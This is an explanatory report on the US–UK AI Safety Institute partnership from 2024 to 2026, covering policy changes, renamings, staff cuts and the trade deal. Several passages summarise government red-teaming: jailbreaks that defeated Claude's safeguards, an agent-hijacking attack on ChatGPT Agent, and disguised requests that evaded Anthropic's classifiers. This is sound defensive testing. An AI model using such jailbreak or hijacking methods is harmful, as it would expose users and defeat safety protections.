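# The US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership after the 2025 change of US administration

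## What was the partnership, and did revoking Executive Order 14110 end it?

The US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership is an arrangement between two government bodies to test advanced AI models together and share what they learn. The two governments set it out in a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed much of the Biden administration's work on AI. The revocation did not end the partnership. It ended a requirement that developers report safety test results to the federal government. The US institute and its agreements remained in place, but no longer had a presidential policy supporting them.

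### The two institutes and the 2024 memorandum

Both institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, launched the UK institute there as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the same week, the US Commerce Department announced an American counterpart inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and named the UK institute as a future partner. The UK institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the US one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They mainly measure what AI models can do, especially where a capability could cause serious harm, and neither can license a model or block its release.

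Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the 2024 memorandum. According to the UK government's summary of its terms, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and contracts. That limit matters because much of what an institute knows about an unreleased model comes from the developer, often on confidential terms. UK AISI's own short notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, also says the two would share access to models, which the government's summary does not mention.

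The institutes "intend to" do each of these things, and they intend only to explore the idea of staff exchanges. The summary mentions no budget, no end date and no penalty for either side if it stops cooperating. The U.S. Department of Commerce's release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, adds only that the partnership would take effect immediately. Governments generally use a memorandum of this kind to record a political commitment without creating a legal one. Either government could therefore leave freely, but the partnership would not lapse on a set date or when a dedicated fund ran out.

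### How the institutes got hold of unreleased models

The most valuable thing the institutes could do together was pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. They depended on developers to give them access voluntarily, and developers could lawfully have refused.

Britain had such access first. In a 2024 speech, the UK AISI described "real engagement" from leading companies after a testing agreement at Bletchley, and said it had already tested one frontier model before release. In June 2024 it tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute, according to Anthropic's model card, as quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The post suggests that the British testers probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper.

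The US institute announced its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, which Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) described as the first of their kind. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) explained that the agreements gave the institute a framework for receiving major new models before and after public release. They were also memoranda of understanding, and Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described them as not legally binding.

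### The joint tests of late 2024

Two joint tests followed before the US administration changed, one on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and one on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both tests went further than the memorandum, which had promised an exercise on a model already open to the public.

Each institute ran its own tests. Staff then worked together on methods and on how to interpret the findings, and both institutes gave the developer their first results before release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the Sonnet exercise parallel testing, which seems slightly more accurate than "joint".

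In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers gave it a task and some software tools, ran each command it proposed in a sealed-off environment, returned the result, and repeated the cycle until it finished or ran out of steps. The table gives the main scores from two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model's score on the same test in brackets.

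| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

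Several of these gaps mean little. On the 40 public challenges, Sonnet and its best rival differ by one challenge. The o1 result on the same set is more interesting, because the model solved three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved. The sources disagree on one British figure, o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks. NIST's summary gives 36%, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, level with the best comparison model. The institutes also tested an early version of o1 that handled tools badly. They adjusted their prompts and software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

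The US institute published its biology findings, but the UK institute withheld its own. The American testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from papers. With bioinformatics software, it outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, according to the Sonnet technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). For the o1 tests, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised the US institute on hacking, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security advised it on biology.

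The Sonnet exercise also tested safeguards, the mechanisms meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The US institute used publicly known "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get around a refusal, and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute also used its own jailbreaks and found that it could routinely defeat the safeguards.

Neither exercise was an approval process, and in both technical reports the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit to release. They had tested for a limited time, on a few kinds of risk, and at far less cost than having people do the same tasks. The tests do show that by December 2024 both governments could examine the same unreleased model at the same time and compare findings, because two companies had agreed to it.

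### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs the federal government, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence.

Under section 4.2 in the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the commerce secretary had 90 days to impose a reporting duty on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report:

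- their training plans, and how they protected the training process
- who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and what they had done in response

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty in section 4.2 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them. Although section 4.2 required companies to report test results, it did not give American or British government scientists the right to run unreleased models, or let officials stop a release.

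Section 4.1 required NIST, within 270 days (by late July 2024), to write guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing it securely, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and produce guidelines for red-team testing. Section 11 directed the State and Commerce departments to work with allies on AI policy and technical standards. The order mentions Britain only once, in connection with a prize competition for privacy technology.

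### Who created the US institute?

Accounts differ on whether the order created the US institute, and the government's publicity added to the confusion. In February 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* described the institute as established "at the direction of President Biden" to support the department's duties under the order. The same release named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had helped design the order, as the institute's first director. She left in early 2025.

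The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute, at Biden's direction, to carry out work that Executive Order 14110 had assigned to the department. The order itself never mentions an AI safety institute. The institute first appears two days later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), which describes the department setting it up through NIST. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency* likewise treats the president's direction to Commerce as a separate step after the order.

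Revoking the order in January 2025 removed much of the US institute's assigned work but did not abolish the institute, which rested on a decision by the Commerce Department. This also left it with little protection from the department, because a new commerce secretary could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. The UK institute was in much the same position, since a minister had created it inside a ministry.

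### The revocation and what it reached

Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which listed it among the Biden-era measures being rescinded. The president later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Executive Order 14148 did not replace Executive Order 14110 with another AI policy, but it required two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions "as appropriate".

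Three days later, on 23 January, Trump issued a replacement, Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025). It made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also started a second review, specific to AI. Officials were to identify anything done under Executive Order 14110 that obstructed the new policy, and agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind it. Executive Order 14148 had already revoked Executive Order 14110, as Trump's letter to Congress of 17 March, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms. Executive Order 14179 is easy to mistake for the revoking order because its opening also mentions revoking AI policies.

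Biden's instructions therefore lapsed at once, while the things agencies had already built or signed stayed in place unless a review caught them.

The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked, because it existed only as a president's instruction to the commerce secretary. The Defense Production Act remained law, and Executive Order 14148 left departments' legal powers intact, so a later president could try to impose a similar duty. The UK institute was affected indirectly at most, because developers had to report to the US government, and British officials could have seen the reports only if the US government was free to share them and chose to.

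Revocation also ended the order's instructions to NIST, though the main deadlines had passed six months earlier. The U.S. Department of Commerce had already listed new guidance and software among the results of the order's first year. Revocation did not withdraw those documents, but it made them subject to the reviews.

The US institute and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the revocation, although they lost political support. According to SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST had described testing under the agreements as building on both Biden's order and the companies' voluntary commitments. The revocation removed only the order. No order had ever required the companies to give the institute access to their models, and they continued to provide it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI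 and UK AISI* describes both institutes testing defences for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, models from later in 2025, under the company's agreements with each. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that by May 2026 the American agreements had new terms to match the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the partnerships "ongoing".

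The 2024 memorandum is the least certain case, though probably not by much. Neither Executive Order 14148 nor Trump's other order mentions it or Britain. A reviewer could still have argued that it was part of the work with allies under section 11 of Biden's order, and so could be cancelled. Both its signatories had also left office, Donelan after her government lost power in July 2024 and Raimondo with the Biden administration. The change of government in Britain had done no visible damage, since both joint tests came after it. In September 2025 the two governments restated the institutes' partnership in a wider technology agreement, which they would have been unlikely to do if either thought it had ended.

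## What did the director's departure, the staff cuts and the Paris summit change?

The agreements that survived January 2025 still depended on staff to carry them out and a government willing to let them work with colleagues abroad. Over the next five months the US institute lost its director, missed the Paris summit and faced reports of mass dismissals. The dismissals were far smaller than the press had forecast and did not include NIST's technical staff. The institutes' research changed more lastingly, because each government renamed its institute and gave it a remit centred on security.

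### Elizabeth Kelly's departure

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, a year after her appointment. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, had called her a "driving force" behind the order. Trump had just revoked that order, so her exit soon after the change of president was not very surprising.

Kelly's departure mattered to the partnership because she had overseen the institute's access to models and its work with other countries. Under her, the institute reached its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and began collaborating with similar bodies abroad, according to Insurance Journal. But the U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* had named Mark Latonero head of international engagement, so British officials had dealt with more than one senior person.

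Kelly's superior, NIST director Laurie Locascio, had also stepped down in January, and Craig Burkhardt, a former Commerce Department lawyer, was standing in. Axios (2025) reported that Burkhardt could serve for 210 days, until about August, and that Trump had nominated nobody for the permanent job. Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head on 20 February. Staff could still run tests and talk to their British colleagues, but it was probably hard for anyone at the institute to promise new joint work while the administration had not said what it wanted the institute to do.

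### The American delegation to Paris

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, was the third in the series that Britain started at Bletchley Park. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, France moved the focus from safety towards investment and AI adoption, and invited more than 1,000 people, compared with about 100 at Britain's summit. Staff from safety institutes still met in Paris, mostly at side events.

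The US institute's staff did not attend the Paris summit. Three days before it, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing people close to the plans, that the administration had cancelled the trips of officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including the institute's representatives. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two White House technology advisers, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan. The cancellations covered officials from two departments, so they are weak evidence that the White House had singled out the institute. But the institute's staff still missed a chance to meet their foreign counterparts in the month their director left.

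Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He made four main points, which Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, set out near the start of the speech:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
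- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and government censorship.
- AI should create jobs for American workers.

He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and criticised the European Union's rules on online content and data protection.

None of this ruled out work with Britain. Vance said that America wanted to partner with every country in the room, and he promised to work with allies on protecting AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, according to the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). An institute that tested models for security risks could fit under that promise more easily than one that described its purpose as AI safety.

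### What the declaration contained

The summit closed with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Press counts of the signatories vary, but the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, France, India, Japan and Canada all signed.

The signatories agreed on six broad priorities: widening access to AI, making it trustworthy, encouraging innovation while avoiding concentrated markets, protecting jobs, limiting environmental harm, and coordinating international governance. The practical measures were modest. Some members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects, and the signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on employment. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there.

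The declaration did not mention the safety institutes or the testing of models, so refusing to sign it made no difference to the 2024 memorandum.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

Neither government explained its refusal to sign at first, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, and the American reasons are known mainly through press reports and inference. CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit Vance's speech, although he did not give them as reasons for refusing.

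Britain gave different reasons. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said Britain agreed with much of the text, but the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) quoted Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, as saying there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with". The complaint about security has some basis, because the signatories call for AI to be "secure" but never mention national security in the text.

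Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, but the prime minister's office denied it. "This isn't about the US", a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), adding that the decision reflected Britain's own national interest. The prime minister's spokesperson was less convincing in saying that officials were "not aware of the US reasons or position", because American objections to the wording were already public. The day before the refusal, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the United States an "unignorable force" when asked about the negotiations, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

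In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought Britain refused to sign the declaration partly to align itself with the United States and partly out of an older preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to see what in the declaration the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, in part because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

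The government kept giving the same explanation. In March, Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain had worked hard on the text but could not reach agreement on all of it. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister, answered a question from a member of the House of Lords with the same two reasons as the February statement, in almost the same words. Because these answers repeat a prepared line, they show that the government was consistent but are not independent evidence of its motive.

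The other agreements Britain signed at the summit are better evidence. Clark listed agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. If Britain had simply adopted the American position, it would have been odd to sign a sustainability agreement while the Americans were objecting to environmental language. None of these accounts describes an American request to Britain. The most likely explanation is that Britain had its own objections and that the American refusal made it easier to act on them.

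The American and British governments' shared refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration probably helped the institutes, because it avoided a new dispute over AI between the two governments that might have affected the institutes' work.

### The forecast cuts and the actual ones

A week later, on 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the US institute would be "gutted". The cuts would fall on probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two of a post and are easier to dismiss. They would include 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research.

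The forecast was plausible. NIST employed roughly 3,400 people, so the plan would have cut about one in seven of its staff. Meyer, whose article called the institute "effectively done for", pointed out that it was especially vulnerable because it was little more than a year old and most of its staff were still on probation.

Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day as the Axios report, was less definite. Some employees had received verbal notice, but officials had not decided how many people to dismiss, and the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

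Critics responded as though the larger figure were nearly certain. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) argued that the dismissals would also damage Trump's aim of AI dominance, because NIST's staff supplied the technical skill to carry out policy and did not set it. His general point holds for any administration that wants technical advice, but his phrase "firing hundreds of AI experts" overstated even the forecast, since many of the 497 worked on semiconductors.

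Axios reported on 4 March that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees the day before, about 15 per cent of the number forecast. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff. Axios did not say how many of the other 31 had worked for the US institute.

That report covers one round of dismissals and does not count people who resigned, as Kelly had, or who decided against joining an employer that might soon dismiss them. But it contradicts the claim that the February plan destroyed the institute. The scientists and engineers who could run a joint test, the people the UK institute most needed on the American side, kept their jobs in that round.

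The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also given some reason to expect the institute to survive in another form. At his confirmation hearing, he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach in which the United States set standards that the rest of the world would follow. Meyer noted that gutting the institute would be at odds with those remarks.

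### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the UK institute's name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed its main concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and it would assess models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

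In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the institute's new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to make AI systems fairer.

That account is only partly right. Rachovitsa writes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute had also studied AI's effects on society. After the change, she writes, its public materials replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. The new wording suggests that ministers wanted less work on those subjects, or at least less attention to it, though it does not prove that any research project ended.

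In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". So the institute could go on studying not only misuse by people but also dangers from a model's own behaviour, which the word "security" might seem to exclude.

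Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. It would share the results with allies but not discuss them publicly. Although the US institute was an obvious recipient, the speech did not name it.

### The United States follows in June

In June 2025, Lutnick's Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety" and matched his interest in standards. The centre kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, which the administration described as "demonstrable". The department also gave it the task of resisting foreign regulation that might burden American technology companies, which had no British equivalent.

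The Americans changed the vocabulary more than the British did. Rachovitsa reports that NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. British ministers moved work on bias to another part of government, while American officials treated much of the language around it as a political problem. An executive order had already called for AI free from "engineered social agendas".

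### Did the new remits bring the institutes closer?

Both institutes now focus mainly on weapons and cyber-attacks, work that both governments could defend as national security. This probably made the partnership easier to justify in Washington, where an administration that disliked "AI safety" still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The joint tests of 2024 had not covered bias, so their main subjects remained within the new remits.

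Rachovitsa argues that the institutes' shift from safety to security was a loss. She defines AI safety as covering the full range of intended and unintended risks to people and society, and security as protection against outside threats and malicious actors. In her view, both institutes now study only security, and harms that nobody researches will continue to seem speculative. She quotes the director of South Korea's institute, who said that safety risks "don't suddenly disappear".

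Her argument is strong on social harms, because the two governments had narrowed what their institutes might study together, but it is too sweeping about Britain. Kyle kept loss of control within the remit, and in 2026 the AI Security Institute, by then part of the Cabinet Office, still described its mission as helping governments understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", without restricting these to security risks. The narrower American wording, "demonstrable" risks, could have made loss of control harder to study jointly, because much of the concern is about systems that do not yet exist.

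Both governments proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024, but could not persuade the other members at the time. But Britain helped lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while the United States took part in neither, according to Rachovitsa. The US institute was becoming less involved in the network, whatever work it continued to do with Britain.

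The US institute's new task of opposing foreign regulation could also have brought it into conflict with the British government. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross said that Britain still intended to pass AI legislation. If that law had placed duties on American developers, the institute might have had to argue against it while testing the same developers' models with British colleagues. Kyle had tried to keep the testing out of such a dispute, telling the Munich conference that it was "not a barrier to market access".

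## Did the two institutes go on working together in 2025?

The two institutes kept working together in 2025, but in most of the work that became public, each tested the same companies' systems under its own agreement. In September, both called this work a partnership but left the companies to publish the findings. The same month, the two governments restated the partnership in the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broader agreement that the United States suspended in December over trade. The suspension does not seem to have stopped the institutes' work, which had never depended on the deal.

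### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how the institutes had tested its systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) described a separate project with each institute.

The US institute tested ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave the institute's staff early access to learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown weaknesses. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but when they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself, the attack worked about half the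 time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The British project began in May and dealt with biology. The UK institute's testers tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. It gave the testers much more than an ordinary user would see:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
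- versions of the models with some protections removed
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse

OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so that the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met roughly weekly until GPT-5 came out in August, and the testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its detection software, but it did not say how long these repairs took. According to OpenAI, the UK institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a general method of attack would probably have set off enough warnings to get their account banned.

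Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They tested several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with no, partial and full protection, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. The testers could also see the scores the filters gave to their attempts, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success.

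Anthropic described five kinds of finding, most of them ways to disguise a harmful request so that the filters missed it. It did not say how many findings there were in total or how long the repairs took. It said it had patched some of the weaknesses. In one case it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider problem.

The companies chose what to disclose, and each had an interest in describing weaknesses it had already dealt with. But the UK AI Security Institute confirmed the main point about access. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

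### Joint work or parallel work?

The institutes described their cooperation in stronger terms than the companies did. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) stated that the US institute's research and evaluations "were completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". The UK institute called the collaboration with its US counterpart successful and said it hoped to continue it.

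Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained what the two institutes had done together. OpenAI's account makes a joint test unlikely, since the US institute was looking for security flaws while the UK institute was testing biological safeguards. OpenAI used "joint" testing to mean its own work with an institute. The Anthropic work was closer to the joint tests of 2024, because both institutes examined the same filters on the same models. But they did so under separate agreements, and Anthropic credited the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without saying which government employed them.

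The institutes most likely tested in parallel and compared results. That would fit NIST's August 2024 announcement that the US institute would give the two companies feedback "in close collaboration with" the British one. It would still be less than the institutes did together in late 2024, when they published joint technical reports.

None of the September statements mentions a new report of that kind, so the o1 report of December 2024 may have been the last. This is only weak evidence that joint testing stopped, because the institutes could have run tests without announcing them. Kyle had told the UK institute to share results with allies without discussing them publicly. In a written answer in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary" on which models were being tested.

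The US institute, at least, kept testing through the disruption of early 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so American staff must have examined its defences in the months around Kelly's departure and the dismissals at NIST, or soon after.

### What the Technology Prosperity Deal added

Six days after the companies published their accounts, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The deal mentions the institutes in the last of its eight items on AI, after research programmes, exports and workforce training.

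The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* gave the institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The table compares their tasks under it with those in the 2024 memorandum.

| | 2024 memorandum | Technology Prosperity Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Develop a shared approach to evaluating models | Work towards best practices in measurement and standards |
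| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | None specified |
| Research | Joint technical research | Improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange staff |
| Information | Share it across all activities, within legal limits | No general commitment |

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is fair, because the governments put measurement and standards first, in keeping with the US institute's new name, and left out the specific commitment to a joint test. The listed tasks are only examples, so the governments did not rule out a joint test, and elsewhere in the AI passage they promised to use both countries' expertise in evaluations.

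The word "strengthens" is harder to justify. Only the task of exchanging staff became firmer, and even that may not have been a priority. A week after the signing, NIST repeated the tasks on standards and model capabilities almost word for word but left out exchanging staff.

Some British lawyers noticed a wider change of emphasis. In Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, Sarah Cameron pointed out that the deal's wording did not reflect the call in Britain's own AI plan for innovation to come with safety, assurance and protection for citizens. Her criticism applies to the whole AI passage, which concentrated on building infrastructure and encouraging adoption. For the institutes, the change mostly confirmed the security remits both had already received.

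The deal did not replace the 2024 memorandum. The governments did not mention the memorandum, but they wrote that nothing in the deal was "intended to alter or affect any existing agreements" between them. Although a non-binding memorandum might not count as an agreement, the governments gave no sign of wanting to cancel it.

The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Narayan confirmed this in January 2026, calling it a "political and policy-level understanding" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Either government can leave by giving written notice, and the deal then ends 180 days later unless the two agree on an end date.

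The most important condition was that the deal would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement whose general terms the two countries had announced in May 2025. The governments' newest statement on the institutes therefore depended on talks about tariffs and food.

### The suspension and the partial restart

The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. News Central TV's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal* cited a Financial Times report that American officials had grown frustrated with Britain's reluctance to address trade barriers other than tariffs, including its food regulations. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) also cites disputes over online safety rules and Britain's Digital Services Tax. That tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social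 media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, and most of the best-known companies it affects are American.

None of these disputes was about testing AI models. The British government responded mildly, saying it looked forward to resuming work "as quickly as possible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

A member of the House of Lords asked how the deal's suspension would affect American and British work on AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government on 2 January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, she mentioned recent progress on quantum research and nuclear fusion but not the institutes. She may have left them out because nothing had changed or because she preferred not to say. The institutes seem to have been legally free to carry on, since the 2024 memorandum and the companies' testing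 agreements all predated the deal. The suspension probably did more harm to plans that relied on the deal for political support, such as the exchange of staff.

Work on the deal restarted slowly, with nuclear technology rather than AI. On 25 February, Christy reported for Reuters, citing the Financial Times, that officials had tentatively begun talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit. The next day, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were still discussing how to resume work on the deal, according to Parallel Parliament. By April, the discussions had moved on to governance and delivery timelines, according to another answer published there.

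The deal provided for a working group of ministers within six months of coming into operation, which would have been a clear sign that the deal was running normally. When an MP asked in May 2026 what progress the government had made on this, Narayan's department replied only that ministerial discussions were continuing (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026), so the group probably did not exist yet.

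The Department for Business and Trade was more upbeat. In evidence to a parliamentary committee that May, it reported "strong and sustained progress" on technology investment and did not mention the suspension. But Kirkwood notes that companies had abandoned some of the investments they had pledged alongside the deal. In any case, private investment is a poor guide to whether the governments were cooperating on AI testing.

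The two governments made new agreements in September 2026. The UK government's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced a joint statement on regulating fusion and a supercomputing partnership, which would use AI, between British and American fusion laboratories. These agreements covered subjects in the Technology Prosperity Deal but not the testing of advanced models. In late October, Kirkwood still described the deal as only partly revived, with the disputes over tax and online safety unresolved.

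### Cooperation through the international network

The institutes also belong to a ten-member network of similar bodies, which includes Canada, Japan and the European Union. In San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to change its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Britain and the United States had wanted. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

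Britain also became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which listed the United States as a member. This gave the UK institute a way to work with its American counterpart that did not depend on the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the US government suspended the same month.

In San Diego the members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several questions they left open, including how much to publish when a full description of a test might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. In 2024 the American and British institutes had already made different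 decisions about how much of their biology findings to publish.

The network completed its first guidance document when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, making scores comparable, keeping records and getting a model to perform at its best. The last of these had caused trouble in the o1 tests. Common methods would make American and British results easier to compare even when each institute tested alone.

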